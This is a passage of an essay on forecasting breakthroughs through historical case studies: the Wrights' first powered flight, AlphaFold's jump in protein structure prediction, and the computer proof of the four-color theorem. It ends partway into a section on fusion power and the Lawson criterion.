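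Newcomb returned to the subject in *The Independent* on October 22, 1903, after Langley's first failure. In the essay's 1906 reprint, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he asks for "a great discovery, not a great invention". He argues that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover something their predecessors had no conception of. Flight is a counterexample to this strong version of the outside-tool model, because the Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a gasoline engine. The magazine version was a little more careful. An extract on the quotation site Todayinsci includes a sentence, missing from the reprint, in which Newcomb says past experience does not make his conclusion necessary.

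The best-known forecast, in the New York Times editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* of October 9, 1903, was a joke. It supposed that a bird might take 1,000 to 10,000 years to evolve flight, and that designers might need one to ten million years because a machine can't strive to fly as a bird does. Orville's diary for the same day, as Appell quotes it, records that the brothers had started assembling their airplane. On December 10 another Times editorial advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money, according to Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011). The Wrights flew a week later. These editorials show what educated people with no special knowledge of flight could believe after watching Langley fail.

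Wilbur did have such knowledge, and he too was pessimistic in 1901. It is unclear how pessimistic he was, because the surviving accounts of his prediction date from after the brothers' success. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes one recollection in which he predicted that people would fly, but not in the brothers' lifetime. According to Aviation Quotations, he said in a Paris speech on November 5, 1908, that he had told Orville it would take 50 years. Orville remembered him saying a thousand.

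Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the 50-year version to argue that a technology can seem decades away even to the people about to build it. The record from 1901 is more hopeful. A few weeks after leaving camp, Wilbur told the engineers that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone solved balance and steering, because every other difficulty was minor and a suitable engine was "entirely practicable". He gave no date, so he may still have expected a long wait, but he had correctly identified what was missing.

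Chanute had said much the same in his introduction, the same month Newcomb's article appeared. He thought that people would eventually fly, at least for limited purposes, and that stability was the important remaining problem. So the people closest to the work judged the obstacles better than Newcomb, a famous scientist in another field, although none of them is known to have predicted that powered flight would come in 1903.

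After the 1902 glides, the Wright brothers felt they could calculate a powered machine's performance in advance. Fallenstein and Mennen compare this stage to a plane taxiing to the runway. The Wrights could now reasonably expect success within a year or two, while almost everyone else was still watching Langley.

### Sudden in some ways and gradual in others

The argument that powered flight was sudden is that the Wright brothers, using a new method, did in four years what others had failed to do in a century, and for a tiny fraction of the money. Control of aircraft had hardly improved before them. Lilienthal steered his gliders by shifting his body weight, a method that no amount of effort could have scaled up.

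Nearly everything else improved gradually. The Wright brothers started with Lilienthal's curved wings and Chanute's bracing, and an engine as powerful as theirs would have been far too heavy if built in 1886. Their own progress from 1900 to 1905 also looks fast but steady, with one or two problems solved each season. The longest flight of December 17, 1903, covered only about 250 feet more ground than the best glides of 1902. It had little practical use, and nobody flew non-stop across the Atlantic until 1919.

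Wilbur Wright explained why gradual progress toward flight would look sudden. A boat that makes 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will still move at 4 miles an hour with one horsepower, so inventors could start with weak boats and improve them. An airplane designed to fly at 50 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower might need at least 500 to stay up. With 400 it wouldn't fly at all, so engines could improve for decades without producing any flight.

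The history fits a mixture of the models. Engines and wings improved gradually until they reached the threshold for flight around the 1890s. Controlling the aircraft still required a new idea, which the Wrights developed between 1899 and 1902. Someone tracking engine weight could have estimated when flight would become possible, but not when somebody would work out how to steer.

### If the Wrights had never tried

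Other people's progress gives a rough idea of how much later powered flight would have come without the Wrights. No European machine stayed in the air for a full minute until November 1907, nearly four years after Wilbur's 59-second flight, according to *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly*, an American Heritage article by a European historian. The Wrights' lead in control lasted longer, since nobody else came close to them until 1909, and then only by following their example.

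The Europeans weren't working independently either. French interest had almost died out when rumors of the Wrights' gliding arrived in 1902, and in 1903 Chanute lectured in France, describing the work and showing photographs. The French misunderstood what they learned and treated the airplane as a car with wings, to be driven off the ground and steered. Without the Wrights, they might have started later and reached the one-minute mark after 1907. But the same historian thinks the British glider pilot Percy Pilcher might have rivaled the Wrights if he hadn't died in 1899, so someone else could have achieved powered flight at about the same time.

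The Wrights behaved as if they had a long lead. They stopped flying in October 1905 and didn't fly again until 1908. Late in 1905 they offered their machine to the French government for one million francs, payable only after a flight of at least 50 kilometers within an hour, according to *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*. When Wilbur flew two circuits near Le Mans in August 1908, spectators who had suspected him of bluffing called it a revelation, though he had made longer flights three years earlier.

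A delay of four years, or even ten, would be short compared with the century since Cayley, which suggests the groundwork had brought flight within reach of several groups. But light engines made flight possible without making it imminent. The French had them throughout those years, along with money and capable builders, and even with photographs of a working glider they took until late 1907 to keep a machine in the air for a minute.

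## Did AlphaFold solve protein structure prediction in one step?

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction means working out that shape from the order of the amino acids. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, predicted the shapes of most test proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. This was the largest gain the field had recorded, but scores on the hardest proteins had started rising six years earlier, after about a decade of almost no progress.

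### The problem and the contest

Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory can take years and requires equipment worth millions of dollars. DeepMind's 2020 announcement, *AlphaFold*, traces the hope of calculating shapes rather than measuring them to the chemist Christian Anfinsen, who argued when accepting his Nobel Prize in 1972 that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure.

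In 1969, Cyrus Levinthal explained why nobody could find a protein's structure by trying every possibility. He estimated that a typical protein could take 10^300 shapes. A computer testing a billion billion shapes per second since the universe began would have checked fewer than 10^36 of them. Yet some proteins fold within milliseconds, so folding can't be a random search. Researchers needed a way to narrow the search, which faster computers alone would never provide.

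In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years its organizers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just measured but not published, or will soon measure. They release only the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes. In 2020, 97 groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

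The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as an average of four percentages:

**GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4**

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström of their measured positions. The other three percentages use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and an atom is one or two ångströms wide.) If the four are 40, 60, 85 and 95, the score is 70.

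Mohammed AlQuraishi, who competed in 2018, explains what the scores mean in the blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). A random prediction scores about 20. A score of 50 means the overall fold is roughly right, and 70 means it is accurate. Scores rise above 90 only when the small details are right too. Moult considers a score of about 90 competitive with experimental results.

### From a plateau to experimental accuracy

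The best team's median score across all proteins rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 by 2002, then stayed there for years, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. The hardest targets are proteins with no detectable similarity to any known structure. Progress on these was almost flat for about ten years before 2012, AlQuraishi reports in an earlier post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018).

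Some researchers tried to simulate the physical forces between atoms, but the calculations were too large even for medium-sized proteins. By around 2010 others were turning to evolutionary evidence, as *Starting at Go* recounts. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to go with a matching mutation in the other. Comparing related proteins from many species can reveal which positions touch, and these contacts limit the possible shapes. Researchers had tried this in the 1990s, but their statistics were too simple. The later attempts had better statistics and, thanks to advances in DNA sequencing, far more sequences.

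These co-evolution methods helped only slightly in 2014, because most of the hard targets had few known relatives. By 2016 they worked well, partly because Jinbo Xu's group and others had used deep neural networks to clean up the signal. The best program's contact predictions were right 27% of the time in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, according to CASP's summary of its past rounds. Twenty-six methods in 2016 beat the best one from 2014, so the field was improving broadly before DeepMind entered.

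| Round | Average of the best predictions, hardest targets | Best team's median, hardest targets | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP7–CASP10 (2006–2012) | Almost flat | Almost flat | Little that raised the score |
| CASP11 (2014) | Slight rise | Slight rise | First co-evolution methods |
| CASP12 (2016) | 52.9 | About 40 | Better contact prediction |
| CASP13 (2018) | 65.7 | Under 60 | AlphaFold 1 |
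| CASP14 (2020) | About 85 | 87.0 | AlphaFold 2 |

AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives the medians for 2016 to 2020. The averages come from CASP, and the 2020 figure is read from a trend line, so it is only roughly comparable with the two before it. The targets also change every round, but easier targets don't explain the jump in 2020, because the organizers rated that year's targets as harder than those of the previous few rounds.

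AlphaFold 1, DeepMind's first entry, also used co-evolution. It estimated how likely each possible distance between two amino acids was, rather than predicting whether they touch. It combined these estimates into a single function that was lowest for the most plausible shape, then adjusted the chain step by step to reduce its value. Xu's group had independently developed distance prediction and published it a few weeks before the contest results. AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold 1's gain was about 1.8 times the recent average gain between rounds.

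AlphaFold 2's lead was much larger. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, an account by some of the contest's assessors, reports that it usually scored above 80 even on the hardest targets, where the next-best predictions scored below 60. Contact prediction did not noticeably improve between 2018 and 2020, which suggests this gain came from a new design rather than further progress on the old one.

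### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for sequences related to the target protein. It lines them up in a table, with one row per sequence and one column per position in the chain. A second table holds information about how each pair of positions relates in space. The system can also use the known structures of similar proteins.

A neural network called the Evoformer then updates the two tables together, as *VHH Structural Modelling Approaches* describes. If two columns tend to vary together, that is evidence that the two positions are close. The network's developing estimate of the shape also changes how it interprets the sequences. The distances must be consistent with each other, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

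A second network turns the result into coordinates for every atom. The system then feeds the predicted shape and both tables back to the start and repeats the process. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports three of these refinement cycles.

Earlier methods reduced the sequences of related proteins to summary statistics, predicted contacts or distances from these, and passed the predictions to a separate folding procedure. AlphaFold 2 works with the sequences themselves, and DeepMind trained the whole system together, so training could use errors in the final shape to correct any part of the system.

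Others had already developed some of the techniques, but DeepMind was the first to make such a combination work. AlQuraishi and a group including John Ingraham had separately built systems that could be trained from start to finish in this way, but these used less evolutionary information and couldn't compete. AlQuraishi's group had also spent two years on networks that handle three-dimensional rotation, a technique he believed AlphaFold 2 used.

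AlphaFold also succeeded without simulating physical forces, which experts had thought necessary for atomic accuracy. The contest's organizers had added a category for refining predictions in 2008 on that assumption. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the 2020 results suggest it was wrong, and AlQuraishi says he too might have thought such accuracy impossible without physics. Experts asked in 2018 to list the remaining breakthroughs might therefore have listed one that turned out to be unnecessary.

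### Whose work counts as effort?

DeepMind says it spent four years building AlphaFold. Training the 2020 version took a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which the company calls a relatively modest amount of computing. But the training data included about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured protein shapes. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, DeepMind's paper on the method, says that prediction methods based on evolution had benefited from the archive's growth, the rapid growth of DNA sequencing and the development of deep learning.

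Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 170,000 structures in the archive took one researcher-year to measure. AlphaFold 2 had 18 joint first authors, and if all of them had worked on it for four years, that would be 72 researcher-years. By this count, DeepMind's project added about 0.04% to the effort already made. Its share is much larger if only prediction research counts.

The right count depends on the purpose, because the effort-based models treat past effort both as progress toward the total a problem requires and as evidence that the problem is hard, since people have worked on it and failed. Measured structures count as progress because AlphaFold 2 was trained on them, but they weren't failed attempts at prediction. Most experimenters measured a protein to understand it, and they usually succeeded. A forecaster who counts the archive as 170,000 researcher-years of failure will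 therefore be far too pessimistic.

The archive of protein structures contains the results of earlier work, which any team can copy for free. A team that joined the field last year can therefore look extraordinarily productive for its budget. Some of that earlier work was partly aimed at prediction. AlQuraishi says the Structural Genomics Initiative, which measured many structures, helped make DeepMind's success possible. Deep learning and AI chips had far wider uses and would have existed even if nobody had cared about proteins.

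Databases still matter for AI systems that don't specialize in proteins. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well general-purpose coding agents could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply without it.

The archive's growth doesn't explain why success came in 2020. AlQuraishi noted in 2018 that the rate of new structures was not increasing, so the field couldn't simply wait for more data. He attributes DeepMind's success first to the people on the team. He also credits its resources and an organization in which experienced staff worked full-time on one goal, whereas university groups constantly lose students and their members need individual credit.

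The forecast also depends on the year from which the forecaster starts counting. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 treats every year since 1972 as equal effort and uses the Pareto distribution that gives each doubling of total effort a 10% chance of success. After 44 years of failure, the chance of success in the next four years is 1.3%. If the count starts in about 2011, when modern co-evolution methods appeared, the chance is 8.5%. The forecaster had good reason to use the later date, because many groups had improved quickly once they had the new methods.

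### Was the jump foreseeable in 2018?

In a 2018 post that some people thought had predicted AlphaFold 2's success, AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend continued, teams might get the overall shape of even the hardest proteins right in about four years, with an average score of around 85. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in two years.

AlQuraishi denies that this predicted what happened. He had warned in 2018 that there was no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and that DeepMind's first entry might have brought a one-time gain. He expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, but AlphaFold 2 achieved 1.6 in 2020. He hadn't expected most predictions to score above 90 until the late 2020s. Even after he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of about 80 across all proteins, well below the actual 92.4.

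How early the result came depends on the comparison:

- **The latest trend:** The average on the hardest targets rose by 12.8 points from 2016 to 2018. An equal gain would have taken it to 78.5 in 2020, but it reached about 85. By AI Impacts' measure, that is only about one year ahead of trend.
- **The long trend:** The best median across all proteins rose from 47 in 1994 to roughly 60 in 2016. At that rate, the rise to 92.4 would have taken about 55 years. It took four, so it came about 51 years early.
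- **One expert's expectation:** By AlQuraishi's reckoning, the result was about eight years early.

The one-year figure makes the jump look more predictable than it was, because it relies on a trend drawn through just two rounds, and nobody knew in 2018 whether the second was a fluke. It also gives every point on the scale equal value. A score of 78 means the overall fold is accurate but many details are wrong, whereas many of AlphaFold 2's predictions could be used in place of measurements.

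The assessors were surprised too. Before they knew whose results they were seeing, one said the group either was close to solving the problem or had cheated. But one target was a membrane protein whose structure Andrei Lupas's group had failed to work out for almost a decade, so there was no known structure to copy. Lupas's group then solved it using AlphaFold 2's prediction.

The contest's scores gave a careful observer in 2018 good reason to expect large gains within a few years, but experimental accuracy by 2020 was much harder to foresee. AlQuraishi judged that the next-best group in 2020 was about where he had expected the field to be. Other teams had passed AlphaFold 1's level by then, so progress would have continued without DeepMind. Within seven months of the 2020 contest, another team had built a program nearly as powerful as DeepMind's, but that team already knew the goal was reachable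 and had heard an outline of DeepMind's method.

### What AlphaFold 2 solved

Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the 2020 results a solution to the classical protein folding problem, "at least for single proteins". About two-thirds of the best predictions were competitive with experiment. By AlQuraishi's count, only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those five proteins were parts of larger complexes, and the other two may not have a single fixed shape.

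Anfinsen argued that a protein's own sequence is enough to determine its shape, but AlphaFold 2 also needs the sequences of related proteins. It learned mostly from proteins packed into crystals, which may differ from the same proteins in a living cell. It predicts a static structure, although many proteins move or switch between shapes. How a chain folds, step by step, is a different problem, and AlQuraishi wrote that it might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve.

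He nevertheless defends the word "solution". Before AlphaFold 2, nobody knew whether the central problem would take a year or a century. Afterwards, in his view, most of the remaining problems were engineering, which can be very hard, but experts can identify the steps. He predicted that going from single proteins to complexes of several proteins would be easier than solving single proteins had been.

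The next contest, in 2022, seemed to prove him right. The success rate for complexes was 90%, up from 31% in 2020, according to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*. But *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the complexes in 2024 were very difficult, and that each group correctly predicted only about a quarter of those. The hardest were mainly antibodies attached to their targets. Antibodies develop in the body within weeks, so they and their targets share no long evolutionary history that a program could use.

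Predictions of how drug molecules attach to proteins are also often less accurate than experiments, especially when there are few similar examples to learn from, according to CASP (2026), the organizers' plan for the latest round. For RNA, a relative of DNA, deep learning was usually no better than older methods in 2024. Knowing a protein's shape is also not enough to predict how strongly a drug will bind to it. The organizers say the 2024 results suggest that performance has plateaued, and they designed the 2026 contest around these weaknesses.

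For single proteins, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found at least one correct prediction of every fold tested in 2024. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room for improvement in predicting the path of the chain, although some local details remain difficult. Newer systems have extended predictions to far more proteins. In May 2026, ESMFold2 produced an open atlas that greatly enlarged the set of known protein structures, according to Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*.

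In November 2026, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of the latest contest, including single proteins and immune complexes. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best result. They gave rankings but no accuracy scores, so the team's win doesn't show whether the plateau on immune complexes has ended.

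## What finally settled the four-color theorem?

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map on a flat surface so that regions sharing a border have different colors. Each region must be in one piece, and regions that meet only at a point may have the same color. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved the theorem in 1976 using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

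Mathematicians had a plan for proving the four-color theorem by the late 1940s, but no machine could carry it out. Flight developed in the opposite order, with light engines ready about a decade before anyone knew how to steer.

### Kempe's argument and its flaw

Francis Guthrie, a former mathematics student in London, raised the question in 1852 after noticing that he needed only four colors for a map of English counties. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published what he believed was a proof.

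Kempe supposed that some maps need a fifth color and considered the smallest of them, the one with the fewest regions. Four colors must then be enough for any map with fewer regions. He could also assume that exactly three regions meet at each corner, since other maps are no harder to color. For such maps, a formula of Leonhard Euler's that relates regions, borders and corners gives:

**4C₂ + 3C₃ + 2C₄ + C₅ − C₇ − 2C₈ − 3C₉ − … = 12**

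C₂ is the number of regions with two sides, C₃ the number with three, and so on. The total is positive, so at least one of the first four terms must also be positive. Every map therefore has at least one region with five sides or fewer.

Suppose a region of a map has three neighbors. Remove it, color the remaining map with four colors, and put it back. Its neighbors use at most three colors, so one is left for it.

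If the missing region has four neighbors, they may use all four colors. Say the northern neighbor is red, the eastern blue, the southern green and the western yellow. Start from the northern neighbor and mark every region that can be reached by passing only through red and green regions. If the marked regions don't include the southern neighbor, swap red and green among them. The northern neighbor turns green, which frees red for the missing region.

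If they do include the southern neighbor, they form a chain that separates the eastern neighbor from the western one, so no path of blue and yellow regions can connect those two. Swapping the colors along every blue and yellow path from the eastern neighbor turns that neighbor yellow and frees blue.

With five neighbors, one color appears twice, say blue. In the difficult case, Kempe made two swaps at once, exchanging blue with yellow in a chain from one blue neighbor and blue with red in a chain from the other. Either swap works alone, but a yellow region in the first chain may border a red region in the second, and making both swaps turns both regions blue.

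Percy Heawood pointed out the flaw in 1890, eleven years after Kempe's paper. He also used Kempe's method to prove that five colors are always enough.

### Replacing the pentagon

Kempe's proof was flawed, but his plan was sound. A *configuration* is an arrangement of adjoining regions. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if every map contains at least one of them. A configuration is *reducible* if any four-coloring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, possibly after swapping some colors, which means it cannot appear in the smallest counterexample. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, no counterexample can exist.

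Kempe's unavoidable set consisted of regions with two, three, four and five sides, and only the five-sided region, the pentagon, was not known to be reducible. In 1904 Paul Wernicke replaced the pentagon with two larger configurations: a pair of adjacent pentagons, and a pentagon next to a hexagon. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, proves that the new set is unavoidable using *discharging*, a technique that the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch developed later.

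Suppose a map contains nothing in Wernicke's set. Each region with k sides gets a charge of 6 − k, so pentagons have a charge of 1, hexagons 0 and seven-sided regions −1. By Euler's formula, the charges add up to 12. Each pentagon then gives a fifth of its charge to each neighbor. Every neighbor has at least seven sides, because the map contains none of the set's arrangements.

The pentagons end with no charge. No two pentagons touch, so a seven-sided region can border at most three of them, and its charge is at most −1 + 3/5 = −2/5. Larger regions also stay negative. The total therefore can't be positive. But moving charge doesn't change the total, which is still 12, so no such map exists.

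Kempe's swaps can't prove that two adjacent pentagons are reducible, as *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) explains. Mathematicians needed larger configurations, and many more of them. In 1913 George Birkhoff proved that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. The six regions surrounding the diamond can be colored in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colorings extend directly to the diamond, and swaps convert the other 15 into ones that do.

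### Heesch's ten thousand cases

Heesch became convinced that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations existed and that it would be very large. In a 1948 lecture at the University of Kiel, which Haken attended as a student, Heesch suggested that there might be 10,000 cases to check. He had checked about 500 at one a day, so the rest would have taken another 26 years.

In the 1960s Karl Dürre, a mathematics graduate working with Heesch, wrote a computer program to test reducibility. The work depended on how many regions surrounded the configuration:

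| Regions in the surrounding ring | Colorings to check | What testing required |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31 | Birkhoff did it by hand |
| 12 | 22,144 | About 6 hours on the computer in Hanover |
| 13 | 64,430 | From 16 to 61 hours for some configurations in Hanover |
| 14 | 199,291 | Too much for Hanover; possible on a faster American machine |
| 18 | Over 16 million | Too much for any computer of the time |

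Heesch and Dürre estimated that 10,000 cases could take 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of continuous running. Having left the university system under the Nazis and spent twenty years teaching in schools, Heesch had little influence when he asked for money for computer time. According to Wilson, Heesch's proposals didn't get the consideration they deserved.

Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer center at Brookhaven National Laboratory, let them use his machine, one of the most powerful in the world. They used it to confirm that more than a thousand configurations were reducible. In September 1971 Shimamoto found a single configuration whose reducibility would prove the whole theorem. Heesch recognized it from his list of reducible configurations, and rumors of a solution spread. The computer rechecked it for 26 hours and showed that it failed the reducibility test.

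### How Appel and Haken finished the proof

By 1970 Heesch had a list of about 8,900 configurations, some with rings of 18 regions. Appel and Haken later estimated the computing time for the largest ones. Each extra region in the ring multiplied the time by about four, so a ring of 18 would take about 256 times as long as a ring of 14. If a ring of 14 took 25 minutes, a ring of 18 would take more than 100 hours, and a thousand such configurations would take over 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

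Haken therefore began with the unavoidable set and tried to build it from configurations that were likely to be reducible, whereas other researchers collected reducible configurations first and hoped to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Heesch had found three features that seemed to prevent reducibility, two of which were easy to recognize, so Haken could reject many candidates without testing them.

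Computer experts told Haken that his ideas could not be programmed, and he announced in a lecture that he was giving up for the time being. Appel, an experienced programmer, heard the lecture and offered to try. They started in late 1972, and about every two weeks they revised the rules for moving charge or the program that applied them, and the output shrank. By late 1974 they had proved that there is an unavoidable set with neither of the two easily recognized bad features.

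Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken tried a simpler case, maps with no adjacent pentagons, and found a set of 47 configurations. They guessed that the full problem would be about 50 times as bad. This was a good forecast of the number of configurations, since it implied about 2,350 and their first complete list had 1,936. Wilson nevertheless calls the guess over-optimistic. *Graph Coloring and Machine Proofs in Computer Science, 1977-2017*, a talk by Appel's son Andrew, gives their 1974 estimate as about 2,000 configurations, within the reach of a computer that had existed since 1972.

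Other experts were less hopeful. In the same year Bill Tutte, a leading graph theorist, wrote that people using this approach were real optimists.

Late in 1975, hexagons were blocking the pentagons' charge from spreading, so Haken changed the rules for moving charge to let it jump over them. Appel and Haken carried out this final version by hand, with 487 rules and about 10,000 neighborhoods to examine. They kept the ring around each configuration to 14 regions or fewer. If the computer couldn't prove a configuration reducible within a fixed time, 30 minutes on the faster of two machines, they replaced it with other configurations.

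In March 1976 the university's administrators bought a powerful new computer and agreed to share it with scientists. At first, Appel was almost the only scientist using it. The pair estimated that the computer saved them two years of testing. They finished the set in June and announced the proof on July 22. The published version needed only 1,482 configurations, because many on the first list were duplicates or contained smaller ones.

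### The progress metric that did not lead to the proof

For most of this period, the obvious measure of progress was the size of map for which mathematicians had proved that four colors are enough. Philip Franklin reached 25 regions in 1922. By the middle of the century the figure was 35, and in 1968 Oystein Ore and Joel Stemple raised it to 40. Their proof had so many special cases that they deposited the full details in a library at Yale instead of publishing them.

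The map size up to which the theorem had been proved rose by 15 regions in 46 years. Extrapolating this trend would have been useless, because the theorem covers maps of every size and no finite figure would have been enough. *Reducible Configurations and So On* (Magee, 2008) calls Franklin's approach too narrow. The work produced new reducible configurations, but these had uses beyond increasing the map size.

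The estimated computing time was a better guide. In the 1960s Heesch and Dürre estimated that a proof could take up to 50,000 hours, and it eventually took about 1,200. Anyone who followed both that estimate and the speed of new computers could have seen in 1974 that they were becoming fast enough for a proof. But few people could have made the estimate, because it depended on Appel and Haken's unpublished experiments.

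Past effort alone would have given a poor forecast. Suppose a forecaster in 1972 counted every year since 1852 as equal effort and used a Pareto distribution that gives each doubling of total effort a 10% chance of success. The forecast chance of a proof within four years would have been 0.5%. Counting only from 1965, when Dürre's program was first testing configurations, raises that chance to about 7%.

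### An idea, a machine or accumulated work?

There is a strong case that accumulated work settled the four-color theorem. Appel and Haken used Kempe's swaps, Birkhoff's treatment of reducibility and Heesch's discharging. Haken told the University of Illinois' *color controversy* (2009) that "We did the last 20 percent" and that four earlier generations had done the rest. This was a modest, rough estimate made three decades later, but the history supports it.

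However, more work of the same kind would not have been enough without computers, even with more mathematicians and more money. Edward Moore of the University of Wisconsin constructed a map whose reducible configurations all have rings of at least 12 regions. Any proof by this method must therefore include at least one configuration with a ring that large, and a 12-region ring has 22,144 colorings. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working full time would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of their harder configurations.

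Haken's change of strategy also mattered. Without it, the proof might have needed 100,000 hours of computing instead of 1,200, about 83 times as much. If computers had doubled in speed every two years, they would have taken about 13 years to become 83 times faster. So the new strategy probably brought the proof forward, but faster computers could have made up for much of what it contributed.

Other groups also had ways to reduce the work. Frank Allaire, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, had better methods for testing reducibility and expected to finish within a few months. He had begun pooling results with Ted Swart in Rhodesia. Walter Stromquist, a doctoral student at Harvard, was expected to finish within a year. Such expectations are often too optimistic, and these were never tested because Appel and Haken finished first. But if even one was right, the theorem, which had gone unproved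 for 124 years, would have been proved only about a year later without Appel and Haken.

The four-color theorem fits the outside-tool model better than flight does. People could describe a method of proof but not complete it by hand, and computers made it feasible for several groups at about the same time. The model also has to account for earlier work on the problem, because computers would have been little use to Kempe, who lacked discharging and Birkhoff's larger configurations. The earlier failures were weak evidence of how hard the theorem would be to prove with a computer, but the same work produced most of the ideas that the computer proof relied on.

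### Does a computer proof count?

Haken presented the proof in Toronto in August 1976, to polite applause, according to one observer. Many mathematicians worried that the computer's work might contain an error. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, finds it odd that nobody seemed bothered about the 10,000 neighborhoods people had examined by hand. But when Haken's son Armin lectured on the proof, younger listeners did distrust the 700 pages of hand calculation, while those over forty distrusted the computer.

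Appel's daughter Laurel found about 800 errors in the hand calculation, mostly typographical, and corrected all but 50 herself. Repairing the rest took five days. A bad configuration was easy to replace, so one mistake was unlikely to invalidate the proof. The most serious error found later took Haken two weeks to fix.

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the original proof and gave up after a week. They spent a year on their own proof, which they published as *The Four-Colour Theorem* in 1997. It uses the same general method but needs only 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge. They had a computer check both halves because they trusted it more than long calculations by hand. In 2004, the computer scientist Georges Gonthier wrote out the whole argument in about 60,000 lines for Coq, a program that checks each logical step. A skeptic now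 has to trust Coq and confirm that the opening definitions, which Andrew Appel counted as 141 lines, state the theorem correctly.

These replies address the worry about errors, but not the complaint that the proof gives no insight. Cohen and Miller argued in *On the Four Color Problem* (1987) that a decent proof should explain why its result is true. Appel and Haken's proof instead rules out a long list of configurations, each for a separate reason. Appel himself agreed that a clean and elegant proof would be nicer.

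Nobody has found an accepted proof that works without a computer. Feghali's *A shorter proof of the Four Colour Theorem* (2024) offered a 13-page argument for checking with pen and paper, and Ding's *A Constructive Proof of the Four-Color Theorem* (2025) proposed another route that avoids reducible configurations. But in October 2026, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues still wrote in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* that every correct proof uses computers.

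The new proof needs more than 8,200 configurations because it establishes something stronger. Earlier proofs guarantee one place where a map can be simplified, while the new one guarantees a number of separate places proportional to the map's size. A program can simplify them together, so coloring a map of n regions takes roughly n log n steps instead of n². Carsten Thomassen, one of its six authors, told Quanta Magazine (*The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, 2026) that he still wants a proof without a computer. If the goal is a proof that a person can check unaided, it has been open for 174 years.

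## Why has fusion power kept receding while its measurements improved?

Fusion researchers have a metric that comes from the physics of the fuel, and between 1957 and 1995 they improved it almost 900,000-fold. It is a much better metric than the largest map size for which mathematicians had proved the four-color theorem, which was a poor guide to when they would prove it for all maps. But nobody has built a fusion power station. Tokamaks, the leading type of magnetic fusion machine, have not beaten the 1995 record, and the metric covers only part of what a power station needs.

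### What the fuel has to do

The easiest fusion reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest. Deuterium and tritium nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only in a very hot plasma. Physicists give its temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees Celsius.

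In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson worked out the conditions a useful reactor would have to meet. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains and extends his argument. Fusion produces helium nuclei, which magnetic fields can trap so that they heat the plasma, and neutrons, which escape. The plasma also loses energy as radiation. Both the heating and the radiation grow with the square of the density, so temperature alone determines which is larger. Below 4.3 keV, the plasma radiates more energy than the helium nuclei supply.

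Heat also leaks out. A plasma with density n and temperature T holds heat of 3nT per unit of volume. The *energy confinement time*, τ, is how long the plasma would take to leak that much heat, so it loses 3nT/τ per second. Fusion alone keeps the plasma hot when the heating matches both losses:

**n²RE/4 = n²c√T + 3nT/τ**

R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature, E is the energy of each helium nucleus, and c is a constant for the radiation. Dividing by n and rearranging gives the *Lawson criterion* for ignition:

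**nτ = 3T / (RE/4 − c√T)**

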